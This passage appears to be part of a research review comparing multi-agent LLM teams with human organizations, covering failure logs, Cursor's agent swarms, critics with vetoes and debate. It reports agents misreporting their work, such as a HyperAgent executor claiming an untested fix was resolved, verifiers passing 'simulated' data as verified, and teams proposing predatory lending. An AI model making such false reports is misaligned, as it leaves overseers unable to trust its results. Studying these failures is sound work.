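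Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave three such tasks to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In one task, four members must choose where to evacuate. One knows that a river is just below the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two members hold a similar pair of facts about a tunnel.

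| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents were better than people at finding the answer when they had all the facts. But discussion closed only 31% of the gap between the first and last columns for agents, compared with 54% for people, so the agents were worse at assembling the facts. Both kinds of group usually failed. Three tasks and one model from early 2025 are too little evidence to establish a general difference.

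Li and colleagues then tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families on 65 tasks, without a human comparison. Groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. GPT-4.1 generated and screened 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it could solve with all the facts but not with one agent's share. This screening built in low accuracy before discussion, but it did not build in the groups' failure to correct their answers through discussion. Larger groups did worse, and models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do better in groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were among the better models.

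The agents could use a fact once someone mentioned it. They failed because they did not consider what others might know and so did not ask. In the supplier example, a manager could approve the Friday delivery because three workers had seen the order page and nobody asked the fourth, who had an email about a factory delay.

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead groups of AI agents and several randomly assigned groups of people on a modified hidden-profile task. How well people led agents correlated at 0.81 with how much they improved the human groups. Successful leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with both kinds of follower. The correlation doesn't show which followers performed better, but it suggests that similar management skills work on both. A designer could test whether a manager agent gets the same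 benefit when instructed to ask each worker what the others have not mentioned.

In urn games, half of people gave up their own evidence once it was 61% likely to be wrong. No published experiment appears to have measured this threshold for language models. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that agents deciding in sequence will eventually fall into an information cascade. But the proof combines the models' output with a Bayesian decision rule, so it does not show how readily an ordinary agent would defer.

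### Human managers who check an AI employee's work

Many organizations now mix people and agents in one chain of command. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. In an experiment, managers then had 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained planted errors. The analysis covers 813 of these managers.

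All managers in the same field received the same documents. A third read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, a third that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, and a third that they came from a human employee named Alex. The researchers scored accuracy with F1, which combines the share of errors that a manager found (recall, R) with the share of the manager's objections that were correct (precision, P):

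F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Managers who believed they had used a tool had an average score of 0.48, which is what someone would get by finding 40% of the errors and being right in 60% of their objections. This is one of the few measurements of how well people find planted errors in office work, though the managers worked under time pressure. No model checked the same documents, so the result cannot be compared directly with a model's.

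Across all managers, the labels had no significant effect. But in organizations that already had AI agents on their organization charts, F1 fell 16%, from 0.44 with the "AI tool" label to about 0.37 with the "AI employee" label. The share of managers who asked for another review rose from 50% to 72%. Managers also assigned 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. The "human employee" label did not reduce accuracy.

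Managers could have good reason to ask for another review, since the experiment rewarded them for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors. Those who read less carefully had more reason to ask. But an extra layer of review adds little if the next reviewer also assumes that someone else is responsible, as many of the officials who passed on Curveball's story did.

The result is tentative because it depends on a subgroup. If 23% of the participants came from organizations that list AI agents on their organizational charts, each label was tested on only about 60 managers from those organizations. These organizations were also larger and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found that size, industry and AI use did not produce the same pattern, but other differences between the organizations could still explain it.

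Summaries of the study have omitted that the effect appeared only in the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes an article by three of the study's authors and a colleague, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an employee. It cites "more than 1,200 managers" without mentioning the subgroup.

These managers checked a draft more carefully when they believed they had made it with a tool than when they believed an AI employee had written it. Chae and colleagues' model judges, by contrast, gave higher scores to work labeled as their own. The difference may arise because people expect to answer for their own drafts, but the two experiments measured different things.

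### AI managers of human workers

In an experiment that Carnegie Mellon University described in 2021, before companies used language models to manage people, an AI manager guided human engineering teams about as well as human managers did. However, the human managers could choose only from a fixed set of interventions and felt constrained by it. For example, they would have liked to encourage their teams.

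Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati tested a newer AI manager in a preregistered experiment in 2026. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* reports that the manager coordinated human workers through communication alone and improved their teams' performance. The Leiden researchers suggest that the harm they found from ordered revisions arises only when both the manager and the worker are language models.

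But the two experiments also differ in the manager's authority, since the manager of the human teams only communicated with them. People might have hedged their claims too if an AI manager had repeatedly sent their reports back. Researchers would have to give the same manager the same powers over human and AI workers to separate the two explanations.

Better team performance also does not show that people would correct an AI manager's mistakes. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), people who worked under AI management said that its instructions were presumed correct and that deviating from them had negative consequences. They had previously been able to question a human manager or negotiate an exception. Without that option, a worker who knows that the valves will be late may still follow a schedule that has them arriving on Friday.

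### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have given the same work to a whole human organization and a whole agent hierarchy. The groups in Music Lab and the hidden-profile tasks had no managers who could reject anything. Wiles and colleagues tested one layer of human review. The experiments with AI managers measured team performance rather than how many errors passed from one level to the next.

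A direct test could send 1,000 invoices, 100 of them faulty, through three levels of staff and, separately, through three levels of agents with access to the same records. Researchers would count the faults that each level caught, the sound invoices it rejected, and the time and money it used. The human side would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory, because employees learn over the years whose reports to trust. Organizations that could serve as the human baseline are also becoming harder to find, because many now use AI agents.

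## Records of agent teams that failed and of teams in use

Agent teams leave detailed logs, and some companies have described how their teams went wrong. These records cover mistakes that the teams made themselves, not ones that researchers planted.

### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs. Most came from two systems that answered research questions. In Magentic-One (29 runs), a manager directs four specialists, such as a web surfer and a coder. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles. For each run, Claude looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure, recorded how it spread, and noted whether anything in the log contradicted the mistake. The paper does not name the models behind most of the logs, which come from two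 collections published in 2025, so newer teams may fail differently.

Errors usually began within the first fifth of a run and passed through a median of five recorded hops before they showed in the result. In 42% of runs, the first mistake was a wrong decision by an agent that had the information to make a better one. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup or a check it had never performed.

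Sometimes the manager introduced the error. In 12 of the 59 CaptainAgent runs (20%), the error was present before the workers started, and in 10 of those the manager had given its group a garbled or substituted version of the task. The workers could not notice because they never saw the original question. Flat teams may be less exposed to this problem. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers corrupted messages between agents. Flat teams, in which evidence could reach an agent by another route, still completed 53% of their tasks, while hierarchies completed about 3%.

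### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The share was 90% for Magentic-One alone. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but none mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

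Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the team responded to signs of trouble in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem came back.

Because the sample contains only failed runs, that result makes corrections look rarer than they are. If 100 runs each had one error and a manager corrected 80 of them, a study of only the 20 runs that failed would find no corrections. The logs do contain some repairs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the mistake that human annotators had marked as decisive. In most of these, the agents had fixed the earlier mistake and failed because of a different one.

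A sample made up only of failures also can't show how often agent teams fail. *MASIF* (2026) includes successful runs, and in its collection Magentic-One on GPT-4o failed in 113 of 165 runs. But that rate applies to an old model on one set of test questions, and the researchers had filtered the logs.

Wang and colleagues report checking Claude's labels by hand only for the 11 runs in which it placed the origin later than the human annotators had. Claude's choice was within one step of the annotators' in 59% of the runs where both had identified an origin. People don't necessarily agree on such labels either. *MASIF* also used a model to label logs, and when two people audited 45 of them, they found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both people.

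A text search, which does not depend on Claude's labels, showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 Magentic-One logs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written, and a user could not have told it from one the orchestrator had approved. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

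### A test that never took place

Wang and colleagues also trace a run by HyperAgent, a programming system in which a planner manages agents that explore, edit and run code. The task was to fix a bug in the charting library Matplotlib that made one slider block the other controls.

1. After the team had changed the code, the executor, the agent that runs code, wrote a script to test the repair. The script opened a chart window, and its only output was a message about fonts.
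2. The executor noted that someone would have to operate the chart by hand. Its report nevertheless listed the steps of such a test, concluded that the problem "has been resolved", and ended with "The above output is just an example".
3. The planner thanked the executor for "providing the results", stated that the solution "has been tested", and ended the task.

Unlike the false supplier confirmation, this error was visible in the report itself, and the planner could have caught it by heeding the last sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system should link every claim that something was tested to a record of the test that the manager opens itself, and should not finish until the test has run.

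### Missing and faulty verification

The HyperAgent log comes from the collection behind *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), which studied more than 1,600 logs and found fewer failures in systems with explicit verifiers. The paper sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. The first is poor specification and system design, such as agents that ignore their task or role. The second is problems between agents, such as withholding information. The third is verification failures: stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, and checking wrongly.

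Wang and colleagues applied these types to their own sample. Verification was missing or incomplete in 44 of the 95 runs (46%). It was faulty in 44 runs, and 22 runs stopped too early. These counts overlap because a run could have several types.

In all 44 runs with faulty verification, something else had gone wrong first, so the shares also do not mean that poor verification caused nearly half of the failures. Sixteen of these runs began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. Each of these errors calls for a different check. A manager that confirms the source of every fact would catch many fabrications but would still approve a well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

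The labels are less certain than they look. Three people agreed closely when they applied the taxonomy (a kappa of 0.88), but on only 15 logs, and a language model labeled the full collection.

Claude also judged which controls could have caught each error. A separate judge that read the evidence the workers had ignored could have caught 74% of the errors, a task description fixed at the start 67%, and a fresh check of the agents' beliefs against the outside world 43%. Returning the agents to a saved checkpoint would have been enough to correct the error in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have made the same error again.

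Nobody reran the teams with these controls. The figure for the judge is probably optimistic, because in 41 runs an agent had the contradicting evidence in its input and didn't mention it, and a judge could overlook it too.

### Anthropic's research system

In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent is the only manager. Several of the early failures the company describes arose when it handed out work, as also happened in the CaptainAgent runs. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it told subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

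Anthropic changed the lead agent's instructions so that it has to give each subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on sources and tools, and clear limits. Rules also match the number of agents to the question, with one for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

The system checks each report by matching its claims to passages in the sources. During development, a model judge also scored test reports on their accuracy, citations, completeness and choice of sources. Human testers still found a problem that the automated tests had missed. The agents chose content farms, which are websites written to rank high in search results, over better sources such as academic papers. Matching claims to passages does not solve this, because a false claim can match a passage on a bad website. Anthropic added advice on judging sources to the agents' instructions, but it has not published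 error rates from before and after its changes.

In Project Vend, Anthropic also had a manager agent oversee a Claude agent that ran a small shop. The manager approved far more of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers than it refused. The AI Village is a public project in which models from several companies pursue goals such as raising money for charity. It began as a flat team with a shared chat, so it offers less evidence about managers.

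### Cursor's coding projects

The programming-tool company Cursor tried several designs for its team of agents while they built a web browser from scratch around the start of 2026. The agents ran mostly on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes what went wrong with each design.

| Design | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Equal agents that coordinate through a shared file | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, and none took on hard tasks |
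| A planner, an executor that directs workers, and a judge | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not adapt |
| An executor that also plans, with no separate planner or judge | It stopped agents, did their work itself and claimed to be finished too early |
| A main planner, subplanners and workers | Cursor kept this design |

In the second design, the judge decided after each round whether the work was complete. Cursor later removed the judge because the agents seemed reasonably good at finishing their tasks. The executor then had to decide for itself when the work was done, and it began to say so too early. Lin blames the number of jobs the executor had, but losing the judge may have contributed.

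The final design has no fixed number of levels, because any planner can create subplanners. Workers report their results, their concerns and any departures from the plan, and planners can look at the code itself.

Cursor also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring perfect code before every change worked no better, since a single typo could halt the whole system. Cursor decided to accept some errors and rely on other agents to fix them soon afterward. Lin calls the error rate small and constant but gives no figure, and suggests a final round of repairs before any release. Tolerating errors in this way fits Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, in which less harmful mistakes call for fewer levels of approval. A broken line of code is easy to fix, but a company loses money immediately when a crew arrives on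 Friday to install valves that have not been delivered.

By July 2026, Cursor had found that errors could accumulate and had made review a larger part of the system. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the old system with a new one at rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Cursor tried reviewers that saw a worker's full log, only its output, or only the code. It graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, a test the agents did not know existed.

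The teams ran on GPT-5.5, on Grok 4.5, or on Composer 2.5 workers with either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 as the planner. After four hours, the new system had passed 73 to 85% of the test, depending on the models, and the old system had passed 11 to 77%. All four teams on the new system eventually passed the whole test.

The old system shows how errors can compound between managers. With Grok 4.5, planners that had no information about each other duplicated parts, leaving the project with three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Agents also kept editing the same files, which produced more than 70,000 conflicts in about two hours. In the new system, planners have to make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles conflicts. The new Grok team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

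With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually answered every query correctly, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The test checked only the database's answers, so it could not detect the excess code.

Lin suspects that the layers of review contributed a lot to the new system's quality. But Cursor changed the reviews, the planning rules and the software for merging code at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much each helped. The comparison also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone into "runaway spirals", because Cursor had no time to adapt the instructions to it. Lin discloses this in a footnote, but companies need not publish their failures. Park and Choi's example of a website team that approved its own useless work is anonymous.

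### People in the chain

Human decisions also affect how well deployed agents perform. In the commercial version of Cursor's system, agents propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it before they start. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* explains that a slightly wrong assumption can otherwise grow into a completely wrong solution. It also reports, without giving figures, that developers accepted these agents' much larger changes about as often as other agents' changes. However, a developer can accept code that contains errors.

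Such involvement is common. A study of 86 deployed systems, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 47% ran for fewer than five steps. These figures date from late 2025, and agents now work alone for much longer. People also miss defects when they check agents' work. In another study Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but overlooked hidden defects, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for specific faults.

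None of these accounts includes a human team that did the same work. In one of the largest projects, 64 copies of a prerelease version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language. The Decoder reports that they wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. A team of human programmers would have needed far longer, but nobody knows whether they would have made more or fewer mistakes.

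## Trials of structured dissent and mixed models

In 41 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent received evidence against an error, but no agent mentioned it. Structured dissent is meant to prevent this. A team either assigns someone to argue against the favored conclusion or has members form their opinions separately before sharing them. Researchers tried this on people long before they tried it on agents.

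### Assigned and sincere objectors

In devil's advocacy, one part of a group criticizes a plan and the group revises it. In dialectical inquiry, one part builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy using one of these procedures or ordinary consensus. Both procedures led to better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

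Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on these methods in a 1990 meta-analysis. People made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized an expert's advice than when they received the advice alone. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

An assigned objector seems to be less useful than a sincere one. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups with an assigned devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more original ideas, while the devil's advocate had the partial effect of prompting more arguments for what people already believed. The experiments measured ideas and solutions rather than the share of errors caught, so they are only indirect evidence of how dissent affects review.

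An agent told to "argue against this conclusion" is a devil's advocate. If people discount such arguments because they know the speaker is playing a role, an agent system, unlike a meeting, can pass on the objection without revealing that anyone ordered it. Agents also don't need to enjoy working together, so the lower satisfaction that Schweiger and colleagues observed may not matter for an agent team.

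### Alternative analysis after the Iraq estimate

US intelligence agencies did not use their devil's advocates and red teams on the Iraq estimate. In December 2004, Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to make sure the agencies carried out alternative analysis. Standards issued in 2007 require analysts to consider other explanations, describe how credible their sources are, and separate evidence from assumptions. The heads of the agencies that collect intelligence must also formally assess the sources behind the main judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate.

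The rules on sources address the Curveball failure more directly than the rules on alternatives do. A red team with the same files as the State Department's analysts would have had no more reason than those analysts to doubt the reports of mobile plants.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms made estimates more accurate, since most estimates are secret and many cannot be scored. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested one technique that the agencies teach, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, on 50 intelligence analysts. The technique has analysts rate each piece of evidence against every explanation. Those who used it were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%. Combining separate judgments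 helped far more than a procedure for considering alternatives. The test was small and used an artificial problem, but experiments on AI debate have produced a similar pattern.

### What happens to objections by default

Agent teams without a procedure for dissent can lose objections much as the CIA did. In the April 2026 study of AI organizations, Shen and colleagues modeled ten consulting tasks on cases in which US regulators had penalized companies. Agents with roles such as research director or web search intern worked on each task by emailing each other. In one task, a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer loans and noted that its most profitable customers were often poor.

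A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed programs to improve their finances. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed to find borrowers in low-income areas and keep them refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, while the team scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business, according to Shen and colleagues.

Some agents in the consulting teams objected, but colleagues who were busy with their own subtasks ignored the objectors' emails and then left them out of later ones. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from those who had cooperated. Other objections led only to caveats. The bank proposal, for example, kept its lending strategy and added a plan for documenting its business reasons in case regulators asked. Similarly, the managers' revision orders in the Leiden experiment led to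 more hedging but didn't change the analysis.

Formal approval did not solve the problem in the simulated software company. One agent planned to maximize views by recommending misinformation and asked a colleague to approve the plan. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the plan without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer makes agents less careful because each assumes that ethics is someone else's job. They base this on reading transcripts and give no rates.

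The overall difference in ethics scores between teams and single agents is better established. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect score, but 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

The gap depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a hospital task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. Team structure mattered little across 90 variations, though hierarchies scored slightly lower on both ethics and business. Shen and colleagues report that adding review alone did not close the gap.

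This study measured adherence to ethical rules in tasks where they conflicted with profit. A factual warning might fare better, but a worker that keeps mentioning a factory delay could drop out of the conversation in the same way if its colleagues are working only to finish the installation schedule.

### Critics with a veto

The objectors in the consultancy could not stop anything. In a system that the company Isotopes AI sells for financial analysis, critics can. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe how it works:

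1. A planner writes a plan and states in advance what an acceptable result must contain.
2. A person approves the plan.
3. Agents write code, which runs on the real data.
4. Critics compare the result with the stated criteria. Any critic can reject it, and the team must then try again.

The critics run on models from a different company than the writers do. In one case, the code critic found that invoice numbers were missing from data extracted from healthcare bills, and the writer needed four attempts to get them right. Without the critic, the later steps would have run normally and produced a plausible but incomplete result.

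The paper covers 522 customer sessions:

| Outcome | Sessions |
| --- | --- |
| No critic objected | 130 |
| Accepted after the code critic's objections | 337 |
| Accepted after the chart critic's objections | 7 |
| Accepted after the final critic's objections | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that the system intercepts over 90% of errors, but their figure of 92.1% includes the 130 sessions in which the critics found nothing. Of the 392 sessions with an objection or a user rejection, the critics rescued 351, or 89.5%.

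Even that figure is not a detection rate, because a session also counts as a rescue if a critic wrongly rejects sound work and then accepts the next version. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they could not measure false rejections. Users may also accept wrong figures, so the 7.9% that they rejected could be well below the share that contained errors.

The final critic rescued only 7 of the 48 sessions that reached it with a problem, compared with 344 of 392 for the first layer. One would expect this if the first layer removes the visible faults and leaves those that no critic can see. According to the paper, the remaining problems involved, for example, a user's unstated intentions. Retries used 38.6% of the computing credits in the 392 sessions, and two thirds of that went to the 28% of sessions that needed six or more extra attempts.

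A small experiment compared the system with a single agent on nine invoices that contained a $40 discrepancy. The system got the right answer in 18 of 20 trials and the single agent in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show what the veto contributed, because the system also had criteria set in advance, several critics and models from a second company. The panel of model judges provides some independent support for a veto, since a minority veto caught more invalid feedback there than a majority vote did.

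### Debate compared with voting

In a typical debate, three agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again, for three rounds in total. This takes nine calls to a model. Nine calls should do better than one even without debate, so a fair test compares the debate with a majority vote over nine separate answers.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with single answers and with voting, using small language models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on grade-school math, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common sense. It had no advantage over nine votes, and on common sense the vote was 2.3 points better. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stopped rising. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*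 (2026) found that debate was slightly better on average with open-weight models, with many wins and losses that cancelled out.

Debate can work better when agents have a memory of earlier experience and estimates of how confident to be. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), debate with these additions beat a nine-answer vote on average with all three models tested. Both methods used the same number of model calls, but debate took somewhat more computation because agents also had to read each other's arguments. The memory may also have held information that the voters lacked. Debate still failed when most agents shared a misconception. On economics questions that a majority of Qwen3-8B agents had first answered wrongly, all three debate methods tested were right less than 10% of the time.

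Two studies from September 2026 report larger gains from teamwork on harder problems. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Zou (2026) let teams learn from 40 practice problems how to divide roles and pass on information. On five mathematics and physics tests, the teams averaged 66.7%, compared with 58.7% for their strongest member with the same amount of computation. Picking the right answer whenever any member had found it alone would have given 59.0%, the most that any vote on those answers could achieve, so the teams must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. Across eight tests, teams gained more where members were better at recognizing correct reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90).

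*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no assigned roles and shared their findings in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately, although it solved at most 8% of the tasks. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents compressed an image classifier to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four separate agents reached 3,160. But Park and colleagues warn that separate agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

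These agents could test an idea by trying it, and one agent's success gave the others new evidence. Debaters on a multiple-choice question have only each other's arguments. A manager deciding whether Friday's delivery is really confirmed is in the same position as the debaters until someone contacts the supplier.

### Separate exploration before joint checking

Discussion lets agents build on each other's work, which voting prevents, but they lose the independence that voting preserves. In December 2026, Lattimer and colleagues tried to get both benefits in a system for research-level mathematics. They had noticed that a simple team gets stuck in one line of reasoning, which they call an "idea basin". Their system first explores alternative lines and then has a team check each promising answer.

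They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agents | 8 | 35% |
| Team of four | 13 | 57% |
| Separate exploration, then team checking | 18 | 78% |

The difference between the first and last rows is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-problem gap between the two kinds of team is less certain, since its p-value would be 0.06 even if the last system solved every problem that the team of four did. The last system added exploration and checking at the same time, so the totals do not show which mattered more.

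Lattimer and colleagues call the early convergence groupthink, but copies of one model may also converge because they favor the same ideas, even without pressure to agree. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting the different approaches the same agents try when they cannot communicate. The simple team solved more problems than the independent agents, so communication helped overall.

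In another test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, but which one was better depended on the task. This fits contingency theory, the view in management research that no structure suits every kind of work. The scaling study by Kim and colleagues also fits this view, since one hierarchy improved results in financial analysis but worsened them in Minecraft. Separate exploration should help most when a problem has many possible approaches, and would add little to the supplier question, which one phone call can settle.

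### Different prompts, different models and different evidence

To make a reviewer more independent, designers can change its prompt, its model or its evidence. These remedies are not interchangeable, as a calculation with partly invented numbers shows. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, the first manager missed 51 of 100 faulty reports. Of these, 30 had faults that nobody could see in the text and 21 had visible faults. A second reviewer that also detects 70% of visible faults catches a fraction 0.7 × (1 − r) of those 21, where r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses.

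| What differs about the second reviewer | Visible faults caught, of 21 | Hidden faults caught, of 30 | Faults left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its prompt (r = 0.7) | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| Its model (r = 0.4) | 9 | 0 | 42 |
| Its evidence (r = 0.8, but it reads the log) | 3 | 21 | 27 |
| Its model and its evidence (r = 0.4) | 9 | 21 | 21 |

The correlations for the same model and a different model are close to those Chen measured, but the 0.7 for a different prompt is a guess. The table also assumes that the log exposes every hidden fault, as it would the false supplier confirmation.

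A prompt can change what an agent looks for. In the simulated consultancy, Shen and colleagues found that agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks such as financial projections did not, though all ran on the same model. An older study cited by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues had one model play several experts in turn. This improved GPT-4's problem solving and reduced invented facts, but it did not help weaker models. Neither result shows that a new prompt lets a model notice faults it would otherwise misunderstand. If a model mistakes an expected date for a confirmation, telling it to act as a "skeptical auditor" may only make it raise more objections in general.

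In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams that mixed different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams that ran on one model. Part of the difference may come from a stronger member rather than from diversity itself, and debate overall still did no better than voting. In the scaling study, mixed hierarchies did worse than those that used only the stronger model. At Isotopes AI, the critic and writer agents ran on different companies' models, but Vijayaraghavan and colleagues did not compare this setup with one in which both ran on the same company's models.

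Shin also tested a procedure in which agents question each other's claims against the source text instead of arguing for a side. Ordinary debate had sharply lowered the score for how well the evidence supported the agents' reasoning. With this procedure, the score was 98% of its level without any debate, so the procedure prevented the drop but did not improve on answering without debate. The score is also hard to validate, because human raters hardly agreed more often than chance on how well the evidence supported the reasoning.

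New evidence made a clearer difference in Park and Choi's website pilot, where the signup count was a better guide than a strong model's reading of the files. None of these studies varied the prompt, the model and the evidence separately on the same task, so the relative value of the three in a real hierarchy is unknown.

### When an objection makes the answer worse

A critic can also persuade an agent to abandon a right answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters debated with copies of themselves. Reading the others' arguments unsettled up to 70% of previously correct reasoning, and agents adopted the most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases. On about a third of the problems in the worst setting, the final vote discarded a right answer that at least one agent had given. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as letting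 each agent revise alone and was never more accurate.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debaters corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones in every setting. But objections, like ordered revisions, can still do net harm to an already accurate team, because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

Calling in a critic only for doubtful cases would therefore make sense if a system could identify them. *Statistical Scouting* tried to identify them from the first three votes on a question. The votes showed where debate would do no harm, but not where it would help.

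Even a vague request to check an answer can introduce an error. In five trials where the single agent had found the $40 discrepancy, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked it to verify its work. In three of them, it changed its answer to a wrong one. A system could reduce this risk by requiring every objection to name the record it relies on, such as a particular invoice. The manager could then check that record before ordering any change, and keep the original answer if the record does not support the objection.
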